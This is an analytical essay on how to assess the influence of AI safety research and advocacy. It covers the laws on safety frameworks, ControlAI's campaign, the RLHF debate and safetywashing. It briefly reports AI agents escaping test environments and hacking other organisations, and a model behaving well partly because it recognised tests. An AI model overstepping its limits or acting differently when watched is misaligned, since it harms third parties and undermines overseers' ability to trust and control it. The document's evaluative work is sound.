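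The same method can divide credit within a company. *Constitutional Classifiers++* lists Jerry Wei as leading the work on exchange and two-stage classifiers, and Hoagy Cunningham as leading the methodology for the probes. The classifier work cut refusals from 0.073% to 0.036%, and the probe work cut compute from 27.8 to 3.5. The division is still imprecise, because a newer base model for the second-stage classifier and general engineering improvements account for some of the reduction in compute before the probe was added.

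There is usually less evidence for the influence of outside groups. Cunningham and colleagues thank FAR.AI, along with British and American government institutes, for attacking versions of their system. This is better evidence than FAR.AI's own statement that its research has influenced major developers, because it comes from Anthropic and describes a specific job, but it doesn't show whether the attacks changed the design. If FAR.AI was the first to report one of the tricks that led Anthropic to replace its separate classifiers, a dated bug report would show it, and FAR.AI should have a copy.

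## Influence on policy and law

A bill's drafting history can sometimes show who influenced a clause. But several groups have usually proposed something similar before the bill passes, so each can truthfully say that it called for the clause and that the clause became law. To show influence, a group needs evidence that the clause would have been weaker, later or absent without its work.

The route from a policy paper to a change in what companies do has five links.

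| Link | Weak evidence | Evidence that helps separate influence from coming first |
|---|---|---|
| Officials hear the idea | The team sent its paper to a ministry | A dated request from an official, or minutes of a meeting about it |
| It enters a draft | A clause resembles the team's proposal | Unusual wording, or an odd number, that the team used first and nobody else proposed |
| It survives into law | The law passes with the clause in it | A record that someone tried to delete the clause and a legislator defended it with the team's argument |
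| Officials enforce it | An agency has the power to issue fines | An investigation or fine that relies on that clause |
| Behaviour changes | Companies comply | A company starts doing something new, while similar companies outside the law do not |

Comparing drafts is often the easiest test. Suppose an institute sends officials 20 recommendations on a draft law, and the final version contains 9 of them. If 6 of the 9 were already in the draft, the institute can have added at most 3. If other groups also asked for 2 of those 3, only 1 was the institute's alone. The institute's support may have kept the other 6 in the law, but showing this would require separate evidence that they were at risk of being removed.

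### How a voluntary policy became a legal duty

The duty to publish a safety framework is a good candidate for tracing because most of the texts are public. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine laws, bills and voluntary codes up to June 2026, all of which include some version of this duty.

| Date | Text | Name of the document | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
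| September 2023 | Anthropic's RSP | Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary |
| May 2024 | Companies' commitments at the Seoul summit | Safety framework | Voluntary |
| September 2024 | California's SB 1047 | Safety and security protocol | None, because the governor vetoed it |
| June 2025 | New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | Safety and security protocol | None until the governor signed |
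| July 2025 | EU Code of Practice | Safety and Security Framework | A voluntary way to meet binding duties |
| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Frontier AI framework | Binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| December 2025 | RAISE Act, as signed | Frontier AI framework | Binding from January 2027 |

The names are a clue to where the California law came from. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the official summary for senators, uses "frontier AI framework" in its list of provisions, but it also quotes the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, using the older phrase "safety and security protocol". Wiener had also written SB 1047, which was vetoed, so he was probably adapting that bill rather than starting from a company's policy.

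When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he set up a group of experts, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, to advise on what to do instead. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, came out on 17 June 2025 and recommended more transparency. On 9 July, Senator Scott Wiener added the framework duty to SB 53, a bill already before the legislature. His announcement, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, credits the group's recommendations. The state Senate had passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May, before he added the duty, so that vote is not evidence of support for it.

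New York probably took the final scope of its RAISE Act from SB 53, but not the idea of requiring a framework. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says that SB 53 "already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois", but New York's legislature passed RAISE on 12 June 2025, almost four weeks before Wiener added the framework requirement to SB 53. The first version of RAISE had much the same threshold as SB 1047, covering models that cost at least $100 million and took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The signed version instead has SB 53's threshold of $500 million in annual revenue and, like SB 53, defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

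The duty is less direct in Europe. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, but *Simple summary of AI safety laws* notes that it does not strictly require a safety framework. The Code of Practice, which explains how to comply with the Act, adds that requirement. According to METR (2026), companies that decline to sign the code, such as Meta, must show in another adequate way that they comply with the Act.

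Much of the original idea did not make it into law. METR's 2023 proposal called for developers to stop improving their models if their protections fell behind. SB 1047 would have barred the release of models with unreasonable catastrophic risks and required outside audits and a way to shut models down. SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework, but lets them choose the safeguards, so a developer that lowered its own standard could probably still comply. CSIS reports that a requirement for outside evaluators was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final version, and that RAISE lost a similar clause after fierce opposition. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the California bill. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that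 Illinois did make outside audits compulsory, in a law its governor signed on 6 July 2026. Based on this evidence, the third link partly happened.

### Who takes credit for the duty

Anthropic says the principles behind voluntary policies, including its own, "have helped to inform" early AI policy, and gives SB 53, RAISE and the EU code as examples. Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project have a more specific claim to SB 53, because the Senate analysis lists these three advocacy groups as the bill's source, meaning they sponsored it. The analysis also lists more than 40 other supporters, including the AI safety group Redwood Research and a council of iron workers. Each of these supporters could truthfully report that it backed a law that passed.

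The sponsors' argument helps Anthropic's case. Secure AI Project and its allies told legislators in a letter that the framework duty was "in line with voluntary commitments that companies have already made". They would have had reason to say this wherever the idea came from, because it made the bill look like a small burden. The letter is therefore weak evidence about where the duty came from, but fairly good evidence that voluntary policies made it easier to pass.

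CSIS offers a rival explanation it calls coevolution, in which the same people and companies were working on all of these texts at once. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio publicly supported SB 1047, then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of another EU group and co-wrote the California report. Some charities also took part on both sides of the Atlantic, in some cases with money from the same funders. The 10²⁶ threshold came from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, not from a company or a state.

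If one person brought an idea from Brussels to Sacramento, her employer, her funder and both governments could each count the result as their own influence. People can also read too much into later jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led the California group, now works at Anthropic, but he joined after the report came out, so his job there is not evidence that the company shaped it.

Anthropic's modest claim is therefore probably true. Voluntary policies contributed to the laws, mainly by making the duty familiar and inexpensive to meet, but no public evidence shows that Anthropic's own policy was necessary. By the time Newsom vetoed SB 1047, sixteen companies had promised in Seoul to publish frameworks. The case that SB 1047 influenced the later laws is at least as strong, since its veto led to the expert group whose report became the basis for SB 53. Carnegie Endowment (2025) partly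 attributes the focus on transparency in that year's state bills to the controversy over SB 1047.

### Enforcement by December 2026

The EU has gone furthest. Its AI Office has had the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. In October, the European Commission sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* on 6 December that formal investigations could open that month or in January and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

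Even a fine in this case might not enforce the duty to publish a framework. The possible offence is a failure to assess risks during internal research, and the Act exempts research activities. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers such incidents. A team that campaigned for the framework duty could say that regulators are using the law, but not yet that they have enforced that duty.

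In California, the same hack by OpenAI's agents was an early test of SB 53. The state judged that the incident fell below the law's reporting threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). Wiener said the governor should have signed the original bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement would depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff for the work, at about $2 million a year, according to the Senate analysis. In December 2026 the attorney general and a state senator introduced a new bill to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). The RAISE Act had not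 yet taken effect.

The evidence for the last link, a change in behaviour, is inconclusive. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* notes that much of SB 53 codifies what major companies already claim to do. Anthropic has written a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the new legal requirements, so the laws have produced at least one new document. Public information doesn't show whether they have changed any safeguards. The companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but had not published a framework by December 2025 would make a better test. If several of them publish their first framework just as a law starts to apply to them, and companies below the revenue threshold don't, the law is the likely reason.

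### ControlAI and 125 British politicians

ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, began contacting British politicians in December 2024 to ask them to sign a short public statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful systems. In a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author assessed the first sixteen months. About three policy advisors had held more than 160 meetings, and 125 politicians had signed, 93 in the Westminster parliament and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About half of the politicians who did not support the campaign before their meeting signed afterwards.

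The assessors compared this with eight other British campaigns. They placed ControlAI "at or near the top" for speed and judged that it had fewer resources and advantages than any comparable campaign. Only some of the eight are closely comparable. Greenpeace, for example, collected pledges from voters, and the Palestine Solidarity Campaign collected them from local councillors. The figures below, calculated from the assessment's data, cover the three campaigns most like ControlAI's. Zero Hour wants a climate and nature law, the People's Pledge wanted a referendum on EU membership, and Friends of the Earth's Big Ask wanted a climate change law.

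| Campaign | Politicians a year | MPs a year | Politicians a year for each parliamentary staff member |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 94 | about 35 | 31 |
| Zero Hour | 45 | 35 | 22–45 |
| People's Pledge | 87 | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask | 118 | 118 | 6–12 |

ControlAI ranks second on total speed. Counting only MPs, it is level with Zero Hour and well behind the other two. Per member of parliamentary staff, it may rank first or second, because Zero Hour had only one or two such staff. But Zero Hour also had 75,000 registered supporters pressing their MPs, so the claim that ControlAI used fewer resources than anyone comparable is doubtful.

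The claim about advantages is stronger. Zero Hour started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency, and opinion polls showed 61% support for an EU referendum before the People's Pledge began. When ControlAI started, only one sitting legislator in the world had signed a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI. Most of the Big Ask's 412 signatures also took little effort, since MPs only had to add their names to a parliamentary motion. Persuading 125 politicians to sign a statement on such an unfamiliar issue is an achievement.

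The authors declare a potential conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some ControlAI staff helped to found. Most of their data on the campaign came from ControlAI, which also commented on a draft. They published the work in parts so that others could criticise it. Anyone can check the number of public signatures, so the conflict matters more for the choice of comparisons and for the conclusion that more funding would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction. The assessment doesn't estimate the cost per signature or how much a signature lowers that risk.

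A signature shows that a politician has heard the idea and will support it in public. In March 2026, a group of MPs went further and proposed an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill. The amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven MPs co-sponsored it, but the House of Commons had not considered it when the assessment came out, so the idea had not entered the bill.

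The number of signatures is a poor guide to whether a law will follow. The Big Ask got its bill into the government's programme within 18 months and an Act in three and a half years. Zero Hour has 246 supporters after five and a half years, and the assessors credit it with no Act. Support can also disappear at an election, as when the Conservative Environment Network fell from more than 130 MPs to 49 in 2024. The party in government largely decides which amendments pass, and ministers hear mostly from industry. The assessors found at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its allies over five quarters, compared with about one for ControlAI.

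If Britain passes a law, ControlAI's share of the credit will be hard to establish. Its statement calls on the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation", so the promise came before the signatures. The group could prepare better evidence now by having its three advisors meet MPs in a random order, since they can't meet them all at once. If the MPs they met early then asked more parliamentary questions about AI than those still waiting, the meetings would be the likely cause.

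### What annual reports claim

Policy organisations' annual reports mix four kinds of claim. Activity is what the staff did. Access is a role or meeting that brought them close to a decision. A text change is a passage that officials altered or adopted because of the staff's work. An outcome is what followed in the world, such as a new public body.

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) mostly describes activity and access. GovAI researchers "provided feedback on frameworks" to AI companies and attended summits. The report's strongest claim is that Markus Anderljung was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU code. He also reviewed a draft of the California report, so he had a chance to influence two of the texts traced above. But GovAI doesn't say which passages he changed, and a vice-chair may spend much of his time reconciling other people's proposals.

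LawAI's *Annual Report 2025*, from the Institute for Law & AI, makes the bolder claim that the team's work "contributed significantly to AI regulatory implementation in the European Union", but it doesn't point to a clause or a decision. The director's "unique legal advisory role" on the safety chapter of the same code also shows access. In California, LawAI recommended changes to the expert group's draft and was "satisfied with the content of the final report", which doesn't show that the group accepted its recommendations. LawAI has published its comments, so a checker could compare them with the draft and the final report in a day or two.

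The *2025 Impact Report* from Gradient Institute, an Australian nonprofit, says that the institute shaped 80% of the government's AI guides for industry. According to a footnote, this means that 80% of the guides one department published from 2019 to 2025 were "co-written or influenced" by Gradient. Co-writing is easy to verify, but almost any submission might count as influence. If there were ten guides, Gradient could have co-written seven and influenced one, or the reverse. The figure also appears under the heading "2025 by the numbers", although it covers seven years. Publishing the titles of the co-written guides and the influenced guides in separate lists would fix most of this.

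| Kind of claim | Example | What a checker should ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | GovAI gave companies feedback on their frameworks | Which company changed what? |
| Access | LawAI's director advised the EU's AI Office | Which passages differ because of his advice? |
| Text change | Gradient Institute wrote six practices with Australia's National AI Centre | Do businesses follow them? |
| Outcome | Australia announced an AI Safety Institute after Gradient Institute had argued for one | Would the government have done so anyway? |

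Gradient's claim to have changed a text is well supported, because the government centre hired it to do the work and a footnote lists who wrote each document. Its claim about the AI Safety Institute is weaker. Gradient made four submissions from July 2023, and in November 2025 the government announced a body with a similar scope. The report acknowledges that many organisations contributed, but adds that Gradient "helped make the case" and "the government acted". Britain, the United States, Japan, Canada and several other countries already had such institutes by then, so Australia had good reason to create one without Gradient. The submissions may have affected the institute's scope or timing, and officials' working papers could show whether they did.

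### Britain's institute after its change of name

A policy win can also weaken over time. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, as the first state body for testing the most advanced models. In 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. Rachovitsa argues in *The UK’s Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* that the institute's focus changed along with its name. The institute dropped references to "societal impacts" and unequal outcomes from its public materials, and the technology secretary at the time questioned whether its staff should study bias or freedom of expression. She concludes that the institute now works only on security.

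That seems too strong. She herself says the institute helped lead the international network's second and third joint testing exercises. Gradient Institute describes working with it in 2025 on ways to detect a model's abilities before they show up in use, which is as much a safety problem as a security one. Anthropic has also thanked British government testers for attacking its classifiers. The American equivalent dropped "safety" from its name in June 2025, yet by mid-2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the companies that let it test models before release.

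Whether the win lasted therefore depends on what the project set out to achieve. If its stated link was "a British public body tests advanced models for dangerous abilities", the link still holds, but if it was "a British public body studies how AI treats disadvantaged groups", it has probably failed. A checker should compare the institute's mandate, budget, staff and access to models from year to year, since any of these could shrink or survive whether or not the name changes.

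### Whether advocacy made things worse

Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, considers AI safety institutes like Britain's the main success of the first two years of AI safety advocacy. He thinks the rest of that advocacy achieved little and did some harm. Writing two months after the veto of SB 1047, he doubted that the campaigns had made comprehensive safety legislation by about 2028 much more likely. Meanwhile, opponents had organised, found money and learned which arguments worked.

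Leicht gives three main reasons. Advocates warned vividly of dangers such as AI-designed pathogens, and lost credibility when early evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Rules for future technology also bring paperwork now and benefits later, which makes them unpopular. Finally, advocates joined coalitions whose other members had different aims, so opponents could portray safety as a cover for slowing down AI in general. He would have preferred to build expert public bodies first and push for binding rules only once the dangers were easier to see. He accepts that this is less persuasive if a disaster could come without smaller warnings first.

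Later events count against part of his argument. He expected opponents to be more effective the next time California tried to legislate, but SB 53 passed the state Assembly by 45 votes to 7 within a year. New York and Illinois then passed laws too. The vetoed bill, which he classed as a failure, led to the expert group, which in turn led to SB 53. Opposition also did not harden everywhere on the right. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point.

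Other events support Leicht. The new laws passed after their sponsors had dropped most of what made SB 1047 controversial, and they fall short of the comprehensive legislation he had in mind. The federal government has also pushed back against state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on them in 2025, before either SB 53 or RAISE had become law. After that failed, President Trump ordered a task force to challenge such laws in court. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes SB 53 as an immediate target of that effort. It is hard to say how much of this pushback safety advocates caused, because the administration opposed many kinds of regulation and the industry had its own reasons to lobby. In the spring of 2026, the White House took more interest in testing models before release, after Anthropic's Mythos model had found thousands of software vulnerabilities. That fits Leicht's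 advice to wait for tangible risks.

The US elections of November 2026 are weak evidence about whether advocacy had made AI safety a losing cause. Democrats won both houses of Congress, but a party can win for many reasons unrelated to AI. A better test would compare candidates who campaigned for AI safety laws with similar candidates who did not. Any new federal law would still need the president's signature.

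Leicht's prediction runs to 2028, so it is too early to judge. On the evidence so far, advocacy probably helped modest laws pass sooner but also made the opposition better organised. Whether the overall effect was good depends largely on whether legislators strengthen those laws or Congress overrides them.

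## When a method was adopted and its benefit is disputed

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is probably the most widely used method from AI safety research. Its adoption is easy to check, since anyone can trace its route from a 2017 paper to ChatGPT. Even people who fear the same catastrophes still disagree about whether it made the world safer.

### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet, which doesn't teach it to do what a user asks. RLHF, as OpenAI used it for its chatbots, adds three steps:

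1. People write good answers to a range of prompts, and engineers train the model to imitate them. This step alone is called supervised fine-tuning.
2. The model writes several answers to each new prompt, and people rank them. Engineers use the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts what people will prefer.
3. The first model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the first model towards higher scores.

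The reward model gives each answer a number, r, and engineers fit these numbers to the rankings with the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = e^r(A) ÷ (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If answer A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A 73% of the time. A three-point lead raises this to 95%. In step 3, engineers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its supervised version. Without this penalty, the model would drift towards answers that the reward model overrates.

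### From simulated backflips to ChatGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. They gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Other researchers had already trained systems on human preferences, but for much simpler tasks. The paper's safety argument for the work was that systems trained on a hand-written goal often meet it without doing what anyone wanted.

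OpenAI's researchers applied RLHF to language models in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with RLHF using a team of about 40 contractors. The contractors preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. When OpenAI (2022) launched ChatGPT that November, it said it had used "the same methods as InstructGPT" with slight differences in data collection. It also listed RLHF's reductions in harmful and untruthful answers among the product's safety measures.

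The method has changed since. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) tested AI raters in place of human ones and reported that the largest of three versions of Google's PaLM 2 agreed with human preferences about summaries 78% of the time, and the smallest 63%. Developers now also reward models for results that a program can check, such as code that passes its tests, so human ratings are one source of reward among several.

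### Christiano's defence, premise by premise

Paul Christiano, who began the work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI, defended it in 2023. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is for people, perhaps with help from other AI systems, to judge its actions and train it towards the ones they rate highly. He expected the basic version to have problems, because people can't always foresee an action's consequences and a system might behave well until nobody could stop it. RLHF was meant as a foundation for better methods, such as debate, in which AI systems argue and a person judges.

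The better methods, such as debate, arrived more slowly than Christiano had hoped. He says he expected them to start giving interesting results with fairly small language models, and was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. The study of AI raters is only modest evidence of progress since then. It measured how often the raters agreed with people, so it can't show that AI help lets people judge work they would otherwise get wrong.

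His second premise is that somebody had to build the simple method before others would take its deeper flaws seriously. Before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, and warnings that RLHF would fail in some unusual way didn't persuade them when nobody had a working version. Later discoveries fit this premise because researchers needed real systems to make them. OpenAI found that ChatGPT was wordy partly because its raters preferred longer answers, and Anthropic later found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well partly because it could recognise tests. But researchers would have had real systems by 2025 anyway, so these discoveries don't show that the work had to begin in 2017.

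The third premise is that RLHF did little to speed up AI development. Christiano argued that safety researchers were a small fraction of the field, that simpler techniques worked nearly as well, and that companies would have developed RLHF once it became profitable. He also argued that holding it back would have hidden how capable the models were and led to a more sudden rush later. He guessed that all his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

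One reader objected that if others would have done the work anyway, it can't have done much good either. Christiano answered that doing it sooner, and in a different way, still matters. That is right, but it applies to the harm as well. If each month of head start brings some benefit and some harm, a shorter head start reduces both in the same proportion.

His defence is stronger if researchers gained more time than companies did. In an invented example, researchers get RLHF 36 months early, with a benefit of 1 unit a month, and products get it 6 months early, with a harm of 4 units a month. The net benefit is 36 − 24, or 12 units. If slow progress on the follow-up methods halves the monthly benefit, the result is 18 − 24, a net harm of 6 units. This is why his mistaken forecast about debate matters to the argument over ChatGPT.

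### ChatGPT and the $10 billion

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He compared ChatGPT's effect to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, partly because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft. He raised his estimate by half after seeing the bank UBS's estimate that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months.

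Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because it was free, easy to use and built on a better model than GPT-3. He argued that people hadn't noticed how good language models had become and would have found out soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He also thought supervised training on good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

Habryka and Christiano disagreed less than it first appeared. Habryka put total AI investment in 2023 at $200–500 billion, so his estimated increase of $10 billion was 2–5%, which Christiano was willing to accept under such a broad definition. Christiano guessed that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, or at least four to eight weeks by his figures, without accounting for the possibility that someone else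 would have developed it later. Nobody has measured any of these quantities. Habryka also worried that large companies with less interest in safety would join the race, which these estimates of delay don't capture.

The evidence is better on whether supervised training alone could have replaced RLHF. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred InstructGPT to the version with supervised training alone 73% of the time. That is a clear advantage, but the comparison is unequal because InstructGPT was also trained on rankings for 33,000 prompts. A company without RLHF could have spent that labour on writing more and better example answers. This might not have been enough because, as OpenAI said in its launch announcement, supervised training can mislead a model. The best answer depends on what the model knows, which differs from what the person writing the example knows.

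Habryka treated Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which became notorious for hostile replies in February 2023, as a further test. Relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, he argued that the next best method produced a product nobody could sell. Another participant pointed out that the chatbot repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not, which suggests that Microsoft had simply trained it badly. The dispute can't be settled by one chatbot whose training history is uncertain.

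John Schulman's testimony is more useful because he led the OpenAI team that developed ChatGPT, as Manke reports. According to TwinMind's machine-written summary, *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning could have come close to ChatGPT. This supports Christiano, although a product that came "close" might still have been less popular and embarrassed OpenAI more often.

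Christiano also named Schulman as someone who would have built something equally good without the earlier safety work, because he specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have listened to a warning. He wanted an example of an RLHF team at a company without ties to Christiano's circle. Google's work with PaLM 2 came after ChatGPT, so it can't serve as that example. Schulman said in a later interview that somebody could have built ChatGPT years earlier, according to TeamDay's summary, *John Schulman*. If so, the technology was easy for others to develop, but companies had also left a very valuable product unbuilt for years, so it is less safe to assume that one of them was about to build it.

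People might have noticed anyway when GPT-4 appeared in mid-March 2023, fifteen weeks after ChatGPT. Kahn (2023), in *Fortune*, described GPT-4 as the successor to the system behind the "wildly popular" ChatGPT. The public already knew from ChatGPT what a chatbot could do, so we can't tell from GPT-4's reception how people would have reacted to it otherwise.

On this evidence, RLHF probably brought the commercial boom forward by weeks or months rather than years. Whether that harm outweighs the benefit depends mostly on how much the early start helped later safety research, and the evidence on that is too limited to support Christiano's defence.

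### When safety makes a better product

Critics object to the same features of RLHF that got it adopted. Ouyang and colleagues found that it improved a model's usefulness to customers more than making the model a hundred times larger did, and it took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. They suggested that, for their customers, spending more on alignment was a better investment than training larger models. They also warned that companies might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning one that makes a model worse at other tasks. A method with no such tax will spread without regulation, but it may also bring in money for building more powerful models.

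RLHF's direct effect on safety was mixed. On tasks where answers should have relied only on the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when told to be respectful, but many more when told to be toxic. The researchers told contractors to put helpfulness first during training, and named obedience to harmful requests as perhaps the model's greatest limitation. A funder could therefore record a success if it had paid for "models that do what users want", but not if it had paid for "models that refuse to help with harm".

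### Testing whether a safety score measures safety

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to find out which safety tests mainly measure how capable a model is. They use the title word to mean presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. They gave each of 26 chat models a capability score based on twelve standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The score was the first principal component, the weighted combination of results that varies most across the models, and it accounted for 71% of the variation in the results. They then calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on capability and their ranking on each safety test, where 100% means the rankings are identical and −100% means one is the reverse of the other.

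| Safety test | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
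| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so several of the safety tests look much like additional capability tests. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests closely track capability. MT-Bench is the most relevant to RLHF because it measures roughly what RLHF trains for. A developer could raise a model's MT-Bench score by making the model larger, then present the higher score as progress on alignment.

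InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same design, with and without the extra training, so size can't explain the difference. The correlation between capability and safety scores matters when someone compares this year's model with last year's. If last year's pattern predicts a score of 60 on a safety test for a model as capable as this year's, and this year's model scores 62, a new safety method can be credited with at most 2 points, however far the score has risen.

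One reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, objected that a developer can exploit a test only if the score rises a lot with capability. A score that rose only from 50 to 51 as models improved could correlate perfectly with capability and still be useless for publicity. The reader suggested measuring the slope as well. A co-author answered that they had wanted one standard measure for every test and hadn't thought closely about which was better. The objection seems right, and the fix is easy because both figures can be calculated from the same data.

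The study also sampled only 26 models. With a sample that small, a measured correlation of 40%, the study's cutoff for "low", is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about zero to almost 70%. The real uncertainty is larger because several models came from the same families. The correlations can also change over time. The researchers think some older tests measured a separate property in earlier models but not in later ones.

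A funder can't judge whether a property is worth having from its correlation with capability, even if that correlation is accurate. A truthful model may be safer than an untruthful one even if truthfulness improves with scale alone. Ren and colleagues accept that capability can improve such properties, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that scale won't solve. A low or negative correlation doesn't make a test good either. The weakest models do best on WMDP because they know little about any subject, including biology. In their study, presented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety test report its correlation with capability. An auditor can ask for that figure before accepting a better score as an outcome.

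### When nobody can observe the final benefit

Many AI safety projects aim to lower the risk of human extinction or a similar catastrophe. Suppose a project would lower that risk from 10% to 9% if it worked. The chance of avoiding the catastrophe is then 91% if the project worked and 90% if it didn't. If the catastrophe doesn't happen, the likelihood ratio is 1.01, which would move a 50% prior that the project worked to 50.3%. Waiting to see whether the catastrophe happens is therefore almost no help in judging the project.

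Critics of auditing conclude that it can measure only stand-ins for impact, such as adoption or test scores, and that rewarding these may do harm. In RLHF, for example, raters liked long answers that looked thorough, so training produced wordy ones. Funders who reward adoption may similarly get methods that companies like for their commercial value, and may lose patience with research on rare failures that no customer has encountered.

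This objection is strong against adding up successful links and calling the total "risk reduced", but weaker against checking the links, because we can observe that a necessary link failed even if we can't observe the benefit at the end of the chain. If a detector was supposed to prevent catastrophe by running in a chatbot, and no company ever ran it, it did not prevent a catastrophe by that route.

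A project may still have value if a link in its planned route fails. Suppose the planned route had a 30% chance of lowering the risk and an independent route, such as persuading a regulator, had a 5% chance. The project then had about a 34% chance of lowering the risk by at least one route. If the planned route fails, it still has a 5% chance through the other.

A project can also cause harm even if a link in its route to benefit fails. If the research that RLHF was meant to support never produces a safe way to supervise very capable systems, much of its expected benefit disappears, but any extra investment that ChatGPT attracted will still have happened. An auditor should therefore list the links and dates for a harmful route, just as for a beneficial one. For RLHF, the links to check would include whether the training made ChatGPT more attractive, whether investors put in more money as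 a result, and whether developers used that money to build dangerous systems sooner.

### When only cautious developers adopt a safeguard

RLHF spread because it helped companies sell chatbots. If a safeguard only costs money, the worry is instead that careful developers will adopt it, slow down and lose the lead to careless ones. Some advocates of regulation therefore argue that technical safety research could raise the risk unless laws make everyone use the results.

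An invented example shows when they would be right. A cautious developer and a reckless one are equally likely to build the first extremely powerful system. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if the cautious one is first and 20% if the reckless one is, so the overall risk is 12.5%. A new safeguard lowers the cautious developer's 5% to 3% but slows that developer down.

| Cautious developer's chance of winning | Overall risk |
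|---|---|
| 50% (no slowdown) | 11.5% |
| 45% | 12.35% |
| 40% | 13.2% |

The safeguard does harm if it lowers the cautious developer's chance of winning below about 44%. So the argument is coherent, but it holds only if safeguards slow developers down noticeably, careful developers adopt more of them, a small lead grows into a large one, and the careless developer is more dangerous.

The premise about speed is the most doubtful, because safety methods vary so much in the resources they need. OpenAI's monitoring of its training runs took enough resources to matter in a close race, while Anthropic's newer classifiers need a small fraction of the computing power that the earlier ones did. Safety research can therefore reduce the slowdown that the argument blames on it. Customers may also pay more for a reliable product, as they did with InstructGPT's successors.

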